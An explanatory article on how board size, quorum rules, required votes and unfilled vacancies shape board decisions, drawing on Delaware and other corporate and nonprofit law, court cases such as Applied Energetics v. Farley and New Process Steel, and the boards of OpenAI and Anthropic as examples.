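# Board size, quorum and unfilled vacancies at mission-driven AI developers

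## How a board makes a decision

A board of directors is the group with final authority over a corporation. At most companies the shareholders elect the board, and it answers to them. The boards of a few leading artificial intelligence developers also have the job of protecting a public mission. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and Anthropic, the maker of Claude, both name the benefit of humanity as their purpose. Both have had small boards. Anthropic's has seven seats. OpenAI's shrank from nine directors to six during 2023, before four of the six removed the chief executive. With so few directors, the outcome of a vote can depend on how many seats the company's documents provide for, how many are filled, how many directors attend, and how many votes the rules require.

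OpenAI and Anthropic are Delaware corporations, so most of the rules below come from section 141 of Delaware's *General Corporation Law*.

### Directors and seats

A director is a member of the board. The board chooses and oversees the company's leaders, above all the chief executive, and those leaders hire and manage everyone else, according to Anthropic's 2023 primer on its own governance. Section 141 gives the board the power to manage the business or direct its management. Open Casebook's *DGCL Sec. 141*, a summary for law students, calls this perhaps the most important provision in corporate law because it gives the power to the board rather than the shareholders. Directors exercise that power as a body and have almost none of it individually. Each director normally has one vote, though a company can give some directors more votes than others. Every director must be a human being, so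 a trust or parent company cannot take a seat itself and can only choose the person who does.

A company's bylaws, its internal rulebook, normally set the number of directors or a method for setting it. If the certificate of incorporation, or charter, which the company files with the state, sets the number instead, only a charter amendment can change it. Shareholders can amend the bylaws, and the charter can give the board the same power. If the bylaws set the number, a board with that power can vote to enlarge or shrink itself.

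It is easy to run together three different counts:

- Authorised seats are the directorships that the charter or bylaws provide for, filled or not. Statutes often call this number the whole board or the total number of directors.
- Sitting directors are the people actually in office at a given moment. An authorised seat with nobody in it is a vacancy.
- Directors present are those who take part in a particular meeting. In Delaware a director on the telephone counts as present, provided that everyone in the meeting can hear everyone else.

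The numbers of seats, sitting directors and directors present can all differ on the same day. Kahn (2026) wrote of Anthropic's "seven-person board" in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* in October 2026. Two weeks earlier, the pseudonymous writer loops (2026) had counted seven seats but only six directors in *Anthropic's corporate structure*, because one director had resigned in May. The difference between sitting directors and directors present mattered at OpenAI in November 2023, when the board removed Sam Altman as chief executive. Fan and Nguyen (2025) recount in *Novel Corporate Governance Structures* that six directors were in office, but one of them, Greg Brockman, was not part of the meeting.

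"A majority of the board" could therefore mean a majority of any of these, and the law varies. In Delaware, a quorum of the full board is a majority of its authorised seats, while a quorum of a committee is a majority of the directors then serving on it. CNMI Law's *Quorum and Voting*, a statute of the Northern Mariana Islands, bases the full board's quorum on the fixed number of directors if the company has a fixed board size. If the board's size can vary within a range and nobody has prescribed a number, the quorum is based on the directors in office just before the meeting. On a board with nine authorised seats and six sitting directors, a majority of the seats is five and a majority of the sitting directors is four.

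### Quorum and required vote

A board can make a decision at a meeting only if enough directors are present and enough of them vote for it. The quorum is the number of directors who must be present, and the required vote is the number of votes needed to approve the decision.

By default, Delaware law sets the quorum at a majority of the authorised seats, and a motion passes if a majority of the directors present vote for it. A company's own documents can raise either number. A required vote higher than a majority, such as two thirds, is called a supermajority. The bylaws can also lower the quorum, within limits, but a motion always needs the votes of at least a majority of the directors present.

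Suppose a board has nine seats, all filled, and a quorum of five. If five directors attend, three votes are a majority of those present, so three of the nine directors can bind the company as firmly as a unanimous board could. A motion needs four votes if six or seven directors attend, and five if eight or nine attend.

Both sides can therefore use attendance to influence the outcome. If the quorum is five, and three directors who favour a motion and two who oppose it attend, the motion carries by three to two. Had one opponent stayed at home, the meeting would have lacked a quorum and could have decided nothing. Had a third opponent attended, the vote would have been tied at three to three, and a tied motion fails.

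An abstention has the same effect as a no vote, because the required vote is a share of the directors present, not of the votes cast. If five directors attend and two vote yes, one votes no and two abstain, the motion fails even though more directors supported it than opposed it.

The outcome of a board meeting can depend on which directors hear about it and how early. Delaware's statute does not require prior notice of board meetings, as the law firm DLA Piper notes in a guide for start-ups, so any protection against a hasty meeting has to come from the company's own bylaws.

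### Written consent

A board can also act without meeting, by written consent. The directors sign a document, on paper or electronically, that sets out their decision. DLA Piper gives the example of a routine grant of stock options when the directors cannot find a time to meet.

Under Delaware's default rule, a board can act without a meeting only if every member consents, whereas a nine-member board might need only three votes to approve the same action at a meeting. The usual justification is that a meeting gives the minority a chance to hear the case, answer it and perhaps change some minds, which gathering signatures one at a time does not. Any director who wants a discussion can force one by declining to sign.

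Chief executives often hold a seat on the board. If the other directors want to dismiss a chief executive who does, they cannot use written consent unless the chief executive also signs, so in practice they have to meet. This is the default rule, but a company's documents can restrict the use of written consent further, and nonprofits have wide freedom to govern themselves differently.

In a case before the Delaware courts, a man named Farley was the only remaining director on his company's three-seat board. He issued himself 25 million shares and granted himself a salary of $150,000 a year. The bylaws set the quorum at a majority of the total number of directors, which meant two, so the court held that he could not validly have acted at a meeting. He could not avoid the quorum by written consent either. Although his decision was unanimous among sitting directors, the quorum was based on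 all the authorised seats, including the two vacant ones.

### Nonprofits, members and public benefit corporations

A nonstock corporation, the usual legal form of a Delaware nonprofit, has no authority to issue shares, so it has members instead of shareholders. "Member" is a legal term here and has little to do with donors or supporters. The charter or bylaws may give members full voting rights, limited ones or none. In a nonprofit, members have no share in the profits and no claim on the assets.

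If a nonstock corporation's documents do not define its members, Delaware Code section 102 treats anyone entitled to vote for the governing body as a member. When the sitting directors elect new directors, they are therefore also the members, and nobody outside the board votes on who joins it. Such a board can dwindle, because there is no annual shareholder meeting at which outsiders might fill vacancies.

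A public benefit corporation (PBC) has shareholders and seeks profit, but it differs from an ordinary corporation in its directors' duty. Under section 365 of the Delaware Code, they must balance the shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects, and a specific public benefit named in the charter. In Anthropic's charter, that benefit is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for the long-term good of humanity.

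The law gives directors a great deal of room in striking that balance. A director satisfies the duty if the decision is informed and disinterested and some person of sound judgment would approve it. In July 2026, in its first ruling on the duties of PBC directors, the Delaware Court of Chancery applied this protection to dismiss a claim against directors who had approved a financing that could give investors nearly 85% of a company. Simmerman, Greecher and colleagues (2026), in *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations*, expect boards that make informed, disinterested decisions to have significant protection and flexibility. Their law firm, Wilson Sonsini, helped design Anthropic's governance.

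Members of the public, whom the mission is supposed to serve, cannot sue to enforce the balance. Only shareholders can, and they need at least 2% of the shares or, at a listed company, shares worth $2 million if that is less. Within these wide limits, a majority of the board decides how much weight a PBC gives to its mission, so how that majority is counted matters more than it would if courts or outsiders closely supervised the directors.

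### Who elects whom at OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI consists of a nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, above a public benefit corporation, OpenAI Group PBC. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the Foundation appoints every director of the company and can replace them at any time. Not For Private Gain, a campaign that scrutinised the company's 2025 restructuring, says that only the Foundation's board can appoint these directors, but that others can also remove them. The Foundation has no shareholders, and its board chooses its own new directors. The two boards overlap heavily. For example, the two new directors that the Foundation announced in July 2026 joined both boards.

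Anthropic is a PBC. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust (the Trust) has up to five trustees, who have no financial stake in the company and elect their own successors. The Trust holds Class T shares, which pay nothing but let it elect and remove the Class T directors. Under Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document for its sale of shares to the public, these directors "will constitute a majority of the authorized members" of the board. By loops's count, that is four seats of the seven, including the empty one. A company owned by the founders casts 50.1% of the votes in elections for the remaining directors, an arrangement that took effect with the share offering. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing as also allowing the founders and employees, acting together, to overrule the Trust.

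The word "authorized" in that filing matters because one of the Trust's four seats is empty. The four seats are a majority of the seven authorized, but the Trust's directors are only three of the six people in office, or half.

### Six directors or twenty

An unfilled vacancy increases each remaining director's share of the vote more on a small board than on a large one. When one director leaves a board of six, each remaining director's share rises from about 17% to 20%. On a board of twenty, it rises only from 5% to about 5.3%.

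The difference between small and large boards grows when several directors leave. Four allies on a full board of nine are a minority. If three of the other five directors leave, the four become two thirds of the sitting directors without persuading anyone. On a board of twenty, the same three departures would raise the four allies' share of the votes from 20% to 24%.

A single departure can also decide a vote on a large board if the board is evenly split, since ten votes against ten become ten against nine. But a small board is more likely to be evenly split. If every director voted by coin toss, a board of six would tie about 31% of the time and a board of twenty about 18%. These figures are only a rough guide to the difference, because real directors often vote as a bloc or follow the chair.

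Small boards also lose the power to act after fewer absences or vacancies. Three are enough to prevent a quorum on a board with six authorised seats and the default quorum of four, compared with ten on a board with twenty seats and a quorum of eleven.

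## The fewest directors who can lawfully act

Section 141(b) of the Delaware Code requires a corporation to have at least one director and sets no higher minimum for a company with a public mission, so the statute alone would allow OpenAI or Anthropic a one-seat board. The only director on such a board is always a quorum. Boards with several seats, most of them empty, are harder cases because the remaining directors must still meet the quorum for the full board.

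### Delaware's rules

The default quorum is a majority of the authorised seats, which is four on a board of seven. Unless the charter forbids it, the bylaws can lower the quorum, but never below one third of the authorised seats. A third of seven is 2.33, so a seven-seat board always needs at least three directors present to do business. The minimum is also three for a board of nine seats, two for six seats and one for three seats.

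A quorum set at the legal minimum lets very few directors act for the whole board. On a nine-seat board with a quorum of three, if only three directors attend, two can bind the company by outvoting the third.

If the charter gives some directors extra votes, every majority or fraction in the statute refers to votes instead of people. If one director on a seven-seat board has three votes and the other six have one each, there are nine votes, and a majority is five. The director with three votes and any two colleagues make a quorum, whereas a seven-seat board with equal votes would need four people.

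A board can also delegate authority to a committee of one director, which is the main lawful way for one person to exercise board power at a company with many seats. For companies incorporated since July 1996, the committee can have almost all of the board's powers if the board or the bylaws grant them. It cannot change the bylaws, or approve or recommend a merger or any other matter that the statute requires the company to submit to shareholders, except the election or removal of directors. But the board needs a quorum to create the committee, so directors who have already lost their quorum cannot create one to act for the board.

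Directors cannot avoid the quorum requirement by acting through written consent either, because enough of them must sign to form a quorum. Under the statute, a person can sign a consent before joining the board and have it take effect up to 60 days after signing, provided that the person is a director by then and has not withdrawn the consent.

A director with a personal stake in a contract still counts towards the quorum of the meeting that approves it. Suppose four directors attend a meeting of a seven-seat board, which is enough for a quorum, and two of them stand to profit from the contract under discussion. If those two leave the room because of their conflict of interest, the remaining two may lack a quorum and be unable to decide anything.

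Nonstock corporations have more freedom. Under section 141(j), their charters can set a quorum below one third or replace the ordinary rules for running the board. Unless the charter does so, the usual rules apply. OpenAI's nonprofit parent could therefore adopt a quorum that would be unlawful at Anthropic, which has shareholders.

### How other nonprofit laws compare

California's nonprofit law, in the text on FindLaw, also sets the default quorum at a majority of the authorised seats. The minimum it allows is one fifth of the authorised seats or two directors, whichever is larger, which is lower than Delaware's minimum for most boards. The articles or bylaws can make a particular director's presence a condition of having a quorum. That director could then stop the board from acting by not attending, but under the law the director's death must not prevent the corporation from doing business.

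New York requires at least three directors, according to Public.Law's *N.Y. Not-for-Profit Corporation Law Section 702*. The default quorum is a majority of what the statute calls the entire board. The lowest quorum allowed for boards of up to fifteen members is one third, according to the New York State Senate's *Quorum of directors*. For larger boards, it is five members plus one for every ten members, or part of ten, above fifteen. A board of thirty can therefore have a quorum of seven, less than a quarter of its members.

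The size of the entire board can be hard to determine, because some organisations fix the number of directors and others allow a range. *Board Meeting Math*, a Lawyers Alliance guide for New York nonprofits, includes a decision tree for working it out. If the bylaws fix a number, vacancies do not reduce it. If they give only a range, the entire board under New York law is the number of directors in place after the latest election.

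The American Bar Association's Revised Model Nonprofit Corporation Act of 1987, a template for state legislatures, instead bases the quorum on the number of directors in office. At least half the states adopted it, according to *Beyond the Board* (2019), a survey of alternatives to ordinary nonprofit boards. Montana's nonprofit code follows the Act's quorum rule, which sets the default at a majority of the directors in office immediately before the meeting. A nonprofit's governing documents cannot authorise a quorum below one third of those directors or two, whichever is larger.

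The model act is a poor guide to any particular state's law, though. Vermont's nonprofit statute bases the quorum on the fixed number of seats, if there is one. The model act has also changed since 1987. The Alabama Legislature's *HB267* (2023), a bill to revise that state's nonprofit law, drew on a 2021 edition and on Delaware's statute.

In the United Kingdom, a charity's governing document sets its quorum. Many charities are companies limited by guarantee, whose members promise a small sum instead of buying shares. The Companies Act 2006 requires such a company to have at least one director. The standard articles, which apply unless the company adopts its own, set the quorum at two and do not let the directors lower it.

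The last column of the table applies each law to a board with seven authorised seats and two directors left.

| Law | Minimum directors | Default quorum | Lowest permitted quorum | Can two directors act on a seven-seat board? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delaware, corporation with shareholders | 1 | Majority of authorised seats | One third of authorised seats | No |
| Delaware, nonstock corporation | 1 | Majority of authorised seats | Whatever the charter sets | Only if the charter allows it |
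| California, nonprofit | 1 | Majority of authorised seats | One fifth of authorised seats or two, whichever is larger (one on a one-seat board) | Only if the documents set the quorum at two |
| New York, nonprofit | 3 | Majority of the entire board | One third for boards of up to 15; a smaller share for larger boards | No |
| Revised Model Act (1987) | 3 | Majority of sitting directors | One third of sitting directors or two, whichever is larger | Yes |
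| UK, charity limited by guarantee | 1 | Two, under the standard articles | Two under the standard articles; no statutory floor for a company's own articles | Yes, under the standard articles |

A minimum board size and a quorum are separate requirements, and a board can fail one while meeting the other. If one director leaves a three-seat board in New York, the two who remain are still a majority of three, but the organisation has fewer directors than the law requires. Washington State law allows some nonprofits that normally need three directors to have fewer after a death, incapacity, resignation or removal, as long as whoever appoints directors makes "reasonable and prompt efforts" to find more.

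### Counting seats or counting people

In the table's example, a majority of the two people in office is two, so under the model act they can meet and decide. In Delaware, they could not form a quorum even if the bylaws set the lowest one the statute allows, because one third of seven rounds up to three.

Some states go lower still, or mix the two methods. The 2016 text of North Carolina's nonprofit statute sets the floor at one third of the directors in office, with no minimum of two, so the bylaws could let one of the two remaining directors form a quorum alone. In Colorado, the lowest quorum that bylaws can set may be higher than the default. Under Public.Law's *C.R.S. Section 7-128-205*, the default quorum is a majority of sitting directors, but if the board has a fixed size, a quorum set in the bylaws must be at least one third of that size. With seven seats and two directors, the two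 can act under the default, but a nonprofit whose bylaws set the lowest permitted quorum would need three.

A board can keep working as it loses members if its quorum is a majority of the directors in office. As a seven-seat board shrinks one member at a time, that majority falls from four to three, then to two and finally to one, so the remaining directors can still pay the staff or answer a lawsuit. But those few directors gain the board's full authority without anyone having decided to give it to them. They also have less reason to find new colleagues, since they can manage without them.

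If the quorum is based on authorised seats, it stays at four on a seven-seat board however many directors leave, so a few remaining directors cannot run the company for long. But directors who lose an argument can disable the board by resigning together. Once four of the seven have left, the other three can do almost nothing except fill vacancies. I would worry more about a few directors running the company where different bodies choose different directors, because if one body is slow to fill its seats, the directors chosen by the others could control the whole board.

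Directors who expect to lose their quorum can sometimes avoid it by reducing the number of authorised seats, if the bylaws let the board set that number. Suppose four directors remain on a seven-seat board with the default quorum of four. If all four attend, three of them can vote to cut the board to four seats, which lowers the quorum to three. If one resigns before the vote, the remaining three lack a quorum and can't make the change.

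Delaware's courts have consistently based quorum on the number of board seats, including vacant ones. In *Applied Energetics, Inc. v. Farley*, Vice Chancellor Laster (2020) cited a 1946 case about a company called Belle Isle. Its shareholders had enlarged the board from seven seats to ten in 1939, but the three new seats were never filled. Five years later, four directors met and issued 75,000 shares. Four was a majority of the seven directors in office, but a quorum of ten seats was six, so the court held the share issue invalid. The court also rejected an argument that leaving the seats empty for years had in effect changed the bylaws, because it could not see how total inaction by shareholders and directors could create a custom that overrode a written rule.

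### One director on a three-seat board

In *Applied Energetics*, George Farley issued himself 25 million shares while he was the company's sole remaining director. The company had developed laser and anti-mine technology for the military and was once worth nearly $1 billion. After it lost its government funding, its board shrank from six seats to three in 2012. One director resigned in March 2015, and John Levy resigned on February 10, 2016. Levy thought the company should close and, by the company's account, opposed Farley's plan to issue shares to the two of them.

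Farley asked at least six people to join the board, and all declined. Five days after Levy's departure, he signed a written consent as "the sole member of the Board". The consent granted shares to a scientist, a law firm, an accountant, a valuation expert and Farley himself. With later grants, the new shares totaled 63 million at a company with about 92 million outstanding.

Nobody seems to have noticed the missing quorum for a long time. Two law firms reviewed Farley's paperwork and wrote opinions supporting the share issues. Shareholders who sued him in 2017 did not raise the point, and neither did the investors who removed him in March 2018 with the support of 58% of the shares. The company also left it out of its first complaint against him that July. In January 2019, almost three years after he signed, the court first found that he had probably lacked authority.

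Farley's best argument was that section 141(f) requires the consent of "all members of the board", and he was the only member. Laster rejected it mainly because of the statute's structure. Written consent is available for an action that directors could take at a meeting, and one director out of three could not have acted at one. Other sections make exceptions for boards without a quorum. One lets the remaining directors fill vacancies, and another lets those who can attend act under emergency bylaws. Those exceptions would be pointless if a board without a quorum could take any action by written consent.

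Farley also argued that the bylaws had changed by implication, either to a one-seat board or to a quorum of one third. A quorum of one would have been lawful on a three-seat board, but only if someone with authority had adopted it. Farley could not adopt it alone, because amending the bylaws also needed a quorum. The shareholders could have adopted it, but they had only failed to object. While Levy was in office, he and Farley could have voted to reduce the board to one seat, since the bylaws let the board choose its size, but it is doubtful that Levy would have agreed, because he opposed the plan.

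The court held that the shares and salary Farley had granted himself were invalid, including 20 million shares he had given to a company his wife and children owned. A buyer who had paid for the shares without knowing of the defect would have had a defence, but the family's company had none because it received them as a gift.

### Void acts, voidable acts and ratification

A void act has no legal effect from the start. A voidable act takes effect unless someone with the right to challenge it has a court set it aside, and the company can cure it by approving it afterwards (ratification). Delaware courts used to treat shares issued in breach of the corporation statute as void, so later approval could not validate them. One faulty share issue could therefore undermine every later vote in which those shares counted.

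Sections 204 and 205 of the statute, in force since April 2014, provide two remedies. Under section 204, the board can ratify a defective act by passing a resolution that identifies the act and what was wrong with its approval. If the act needed shareholder approval, the board must also ask the shareholders to vote. The board must have a quorum when it ratifies, so a board with too few directors for a quorum has to find new ones first. Under section 205, the Court of Chancery can validate the act. The company, any director or any shareholder can apply, including someone whose shares are in dispute.

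The company argued that no court could validate Farley's acts, because a company without a quorum has no power to act at all. Laster disagreed, reasoning that Delaware gives every corporation the power to issue shares and pay its officers. Farley had used that power without proper approval, and sections 204 and 205 exist to repair such failures. His acts were invalid, but he could ask the court to validate them, and Laster left that request to be decided at trial.

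A court can repair an action only if someone tried to take it at the time, so a company cannot use the process to backdate a decision it now wishes it had made. Farley's share issues easily met this requirement, because he had signed consents and obtained a share certificate. The evidence for his salary was much weaker, consisting mainly of securities filings and his own testimony.

A company also cannot use ratification to override a refusal. In an earlier case, Paul Nguyen, the ousted founder of View, held most of its common stock and withdrew his consent to a financing. View went ahead, and raised more than $500 million in four later rounds before an arbitrator ruled for Nguyen. The court would not let View ratify the financing, because Nguyen had refused consent, which is different from a failure to ask him properly.

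This distinction made Levy's resignation important. If Farley had issued the shares while Levy was still a director and opposed to the plan, Laster would have treated Levy's opposition as a rejection that validation could not cure. Once Levy resigned, he no longer had a vote to reject the plan. A director who resigns in protest may therefore make it easier for a court to approve the decision that prompted the resignation. Validation repairs only the defect in approval, however, so Farley would still have had to show that paying himself was fair to the company.

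### Two members of a five-seat public board

The United States Supreme Court dealt with a similar shortage in *New Process Steel v. National Labor Relations Board*. The National Labor Relations Board (NLRB), the federal agency that decides disputes between employers, workers and unions, has five seats and a quorum of three. Its statute also lets it delegate its powers to a group of at least three members, two of whom are a quorum.

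In December 2007 the NLRB had four members, two of whose terms were about to end. On December 20 the four delegated all of the board's authority to a group of three, according to Fisher Phillips' *Supreme Court Rules That Two-Member NLRB Did Not Have Authority To Act*. One of the three left at the end of the year. The other two, Wilma Liebman, a Democrat, and Peter Schaumber, a Republican, continued as a quorum of the group. By March 2010 they had decided almost 600 cases, including one against New Process Steel.

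The company challenged the decision and lost in the federal appeals court in Chicago. In its brief to the Supreme Court, the National Labor Relations Board defined the question as whether it could act with two of its five seats filled after delegating its powers to a group that included those two members. On June 17, 2010, the Court ruled five to four that it could not.

Justice John Paul Stevens, writing for the majority, relied on the requirement that the board have a quorum of three "at all times". As Mondaq (2010) summarised the reasoning, two members of a group could act when the third was disqualified, but the board still needed three sitting members. Unlike a vacancy, disqualification from one case leaves the member in office. Justice Anthony Kennedy, for the four dissenters, thought that the statute's plain words allowed two members of a properly created group to act, and that Congress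 had wanted the agency to keep working when it was short of members.

The ruling reversed the judgment against New Process Steel and put hundreds of other decisions in doubt. Faegre Drinker's *Supreme Court Decides New Process Steel, L.P. v. National Labor Relations Board* (2010) went further and said the Court had invalidated the two-member board's decisions. New Process Steel did not win outright, because the appeals court sent its case back to the National Labor Relations Board for further proceedings, as the agency's *New Process Steel, LP* recounts.

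The Supreme Court was interpreting a labour statute, so its ruling does not bind companies, and Delaware's rule for committees is more lenient. A committee's default quorum depends only on the directors then serving, so a three-member committee that loses one member can still act with two. A board that expected several resignations could try to prepare by delegating its powers to a committee while it still had a quorum. It is less clear whether a court would let that committee run the company indefinitely after the full board had lost its quorum. Laster's reading of the statute, in which directors need a quorum unless a specific provision excuses them, supports arguments on both sides. The committee would have its own quorum under a specific provision, but the company would operate for months without a board that could supervise the committee or replace its members.

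## How an empty seat changes the votes needed to win

An empty seat can change the outcome of a vote even when the board has more than enough directors for a quorum. The effect depends on whether the number of remaining directors is odd or even, and on whether the rules count the empty seat when setting the number of votes needed.

### Counting a majority

A majority of N people or seats is half of N, rounded down to a whole number, plus 1. Half of seven is 3.5, which rounds down to 3, so a majority of seven is 4. Half of six is 3, so a majority of six is also 4.

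*Measuring social consensus* (2024), a formal study of voting rules, points out that the quorum and the required vote can be based on different totals. Delaware bases the quorum on the number of authorised seats and the required vote on the number of directors present. Nevada bases the quorum on the number of sitting directors. If two directors resign from a five-seat board, the quorum is three in Delaware and two in Nevada, according to *Why Does Determining A Quorum Have To Be So Complicated?* (2014), an article on corporate law.

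The table below applies both quorum rules, with one vote for each director. The last two columns show the fewest votes that can pass a motion, which is a majority of the minimum quorum.

| Authorised seats | Vacancies | Quorum on authorised seats | Quorum on sitting directors | Votes needed if all attend | Fewest winning votes (authorised-seat quorum) | Fewest winning votes (sitting-director quorum) |
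|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | Cannot act | 1 |
| 3 | 3 | 2 | No directors | No directors | Cannot act | Cannot act |
| 5 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 5 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 5 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 5 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 | Cannot act | 2 |
| 7 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| 7 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| 7 | 2 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
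| 7 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| 9 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| 9 | 1 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| 9 | 2 | 5 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| 9 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |

On a nine-seat board, a majority of all seats and a majority of sitting directors are both five until the second vacancy, when the latter falls to four. In *Mecleary v. John S. Mecleary, Inc* (1923), a Delaware Court of Chancery case, four directors of a nine-seat board with two vacancies tried to fill one of the empty seats. They were a majority of the seven sitting directors but not of the nine seats, so they had no quorum and the election failed.

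Companies can also disagree about which seats to count. In 1936 California's Supreme Court upheld a decision by three directors, a majority of the original five seats, at a company that had enlarged its board to nine but never filled the new seats. *Why Does Determining A Quorum Have To Be So Complicated?* reports that a Delaware court reached the same result in 1948, in a later ruling in the Belle Isle dispute. But in 2020 Laster relied on the stricter 1946 ruling, so a Delaware board would take a risk by leaving new, unfilled seats out of the count.

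### From a minority to a majority in two departures

Suppose a seven-seat board has a bloc of three directors who always vote together, and the other four oppose them. Everyone attends.

With all seven seats filled, the bloc loses four votes to three. If one opponent resigns, the vote is three to three. A majority of six is still four, so the bloc can now block its opponents' proposals but still can't pass its own. If a second opponent resigns, a majority of the remaining five is three, so the bloc wins every vote three to two.

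The two resignations have different effects because a departure from an odd-numbered board doesn't change the number of votes needed for a majority. When a board shrinks from seven directors to six, a motion still needs four votes, so the required share rises from 57% to 67%, which helps those who want no change. A departure from an even-numbered board lowers the number of votes needed by one, which helps those who want to act.

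A company can prevent the second change by requiring a majority of all authorised seats for a decision. The bloc of three would then need four votes however many opponents left, but so would any other group. With five directors in office, two could block any motion. The requirement is harder to meet even when every seat is filled. National Parliamentarian (2020), a journal on meeting procedure, gives the example of a twenty-member board that votes nine to eight, with three members abstaining or absent. The motion has a majority of the votes cast but falls short of the eleven needed for a majority of the membership.

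Under Delaware's default rule, nine votes would be too few if the three directors attended and abstained, but enough if they missed the meeting.

### Blocking by absence

To prevent a quorum, the number of directors who stay away must equal the number of sitting directors minus the quorum, plus one. On a full nine-seat board with a quorum of five, it takes five directors, who could have won the vote by attending. With three vacancies and the same quorum, it takes only two, so two directors who would lose a vote four to two can prevent the meeting from deciding anything. If the quorum fell to four (a majority of the six sitting directors), three would have to stay away.

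In 1957, the board of Loew's, the film company that owned MGM, had thirteen seats and a quorum of seven. Two factions had agreed that each would choose six directors and that the thirteenth would be neutral. Then the neutral director resigned, along with two allies of the president, Joseph Vogel, and one ally of his rival, Joseph Tomlinson. That left five directors for Tomlinson and four for Vogel. Vogel's four stayed away from a meeting in July, where the other five, two short of the quorum, tried to fill two vacancies. If the quorum had been a majority of the nine sitting directors, five would have been enough.

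In *Campbell v. Loew's, Incorporated*, a shareholder asked the court to order the four directors on Vogel's side to attend board meetings. Seitz (1957) wrote that a concerted boycott might be improper in some circumstances. He refused the order because resignations alone would have given Tomlinson's side an absolute majority at the meetings, and because the shareholders were about to vote on the empty seats themselves.

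In *Tomlinson v. Loew's* (1957), Delaware's Supreme Court read the company's bylaws as letting directors fill vacancies without a quorum only if fewer than a quorum remained in office. Nine directors remained, enough for a quorum, so the exception did not apply. If Vogel's four allies had resigned, the other five directors could have used the exception to fill the vacancies, so the four gained more by staying in office.

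Delaware judges have had less sympathy for shareholders who break a quorum. In the Court of Chancery's *Hexter v. Columbia Baking Co* (1929), two men walked out of an annual meeting because they expected to lose. The court objected that they were trying to prevent an election that the law required at that meeting. A board that expects boycotts therefore cannot be sure whether a court will allow them.

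### Rounding two thirds

A two-thirds vote requires two thirds of N, rounded up to a whole number. Rounding can make a small board need noticeably more than two thirds, and a vacancy can raise or lower the share required. The percentages below are shares of the sitting directors.

| Authorised seats | Sitting directors | Two thirds of authorised seats | Two thirds of sitting directors |
|---|---|---|---|
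| 9 | 9 | 6 (67%) | 6 (67%) |
| 9 | 8 | 6 (75%) | 6 (75%) |
| 9 | 7 | 6 (86%) | 5 (71%) |
| 9 | 6 | 6 (100%) | 4 (67%) |
| 7 | 7 | 5 (71%) | 5 (71%) |
| 7 | 6 | 5 (83%) | 4 (67%) |
| 7 | 5 | 5 (100%) | 4 (80%) |
| 7 | 4 | Impossible | 3 (75%) |

If empty seats count toward the total, each vacancy makes a supermajority harder to reach. With enough vacancies, one dissenter can block it, and with more, even a unanimous vote falls short. If empty seats do not count, a vacancy can raise or lower the share of sitting directors needed. Under a two-thirds rule, one vacancy raises that share from 67% (six of nine) to 75% (six of eight) on a nine-seat board, but lowers it from 71% (five of seven) to 67% (four of six) on a seven-seat board.

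When a supermajority protects a mission, it can matter a great deal whether the percentage applies to all board seats or only to sitting directors. In 2024, changing the Trust provisions in Anthropic's charter required at least 75% of the board, according to *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* (2024), a post from the AI Lab Watch newsletter. If a seven-seat board has six directors, 75% of the seats rounds up to six votes, so any one director could block a change. Counting only sitting directors lowers the requirement to five votes, so it would take two directors to block one.

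Meetings that follow Robert's Rules, the best-known American manual of procedure, usually avoid this ambiguity because they require two thirds of the votes cast. Robert's Rules' *Frequently Asked Questions* gives the example of a motion with 34 votes against it, which needs at least 68 in favour. Empty seats, absences and abstentions don't affect the calculation. The disadvantage is that a supermajority can consist of very few people, since two votes to one is enough if nobody else votes.

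### How often a quorum turns up

Directors also miss meetings for ordinary reasons. If each director attends 80% of meetings, independently of the others, a full board of nine with a quorum of five would have a quorum at about 98% of its meetings.

With three seats empty, all six remaining directors attend 26% of meetings (0.8⁶) and exactly five attend 39%. If the quorum is still five, only about 66% of meetings have a quorum. If it is four, about 90% do. Failed meetings, which are rare when no seats are empty, now happen about a third of the time under the first rule and a tenth of the time under the second.

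Directors do not decide independently whether to attend, since they may travel to the same event or boycott the same meeting. If three of the six always attend or stay away together, and each director still attends 80% of the time, the chance of a quorum of five rises to 72% and the chance of a quorum of four falls to 79%, so most of the advantage of the lower quorum disappears.

Assuming 80% attendance also probably overstates the effect of accidental absences, since directors can join by telephone and a company can schedule meetings around them. At 95% attendance, again with independent absences, six directors would reach a quorum of five 97% of the time and a quorum of four more than 99% of the time. If directors usually attend, the choice of quorum rule matters mainly when some stay away on purpose.

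### Choosing between the quorum rules

Counting all authorised seats, including vacant ones, prevents the few remaining members from acting for the whole board. In the ruling against the two-member National Labor Relations Board, Justice Stevens compared the board's delegation of power to a tail that would "continue to wag after the dog died" (quoted in Keith, 2010, *Supreme Court rules that NLRB lacked authority to issue decisions*).

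Basing the quorum on sitting directors rather than all seats keeps departures from leaving a board unable to act. *Quorum Calculations* (Allen, 2014) recommends this method for the committees of local governments in North Carolina. In its example, a seven-member advisory board with three vacancies needs all four remaining members for a quorum if empty seats count as part of the membership, but only three if they do not. Under state law, vacancies reduce the quorum of a city council but not that of a board of county commissioners.

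The United States House of Representatives also counts only the members it has. Its quorum is 218 when all 435 seats are filled and 217 when membership falls to 432, according to its publication *House Practice*. A collection of precedents from the GPO, the federal government's printer, traces the rule to conditions between 1861 and 1891, a period that began with the Civil War, when the seceding states' seats were empty. At a hearing in the early 2000s, the House Committee on Rules worried that an attack could leave many members alive but incapacitated, because the rules at the time did not lower the quorum in that case. A company that counts only sitting directors has the same problem when a director is too ill to attend or resign.

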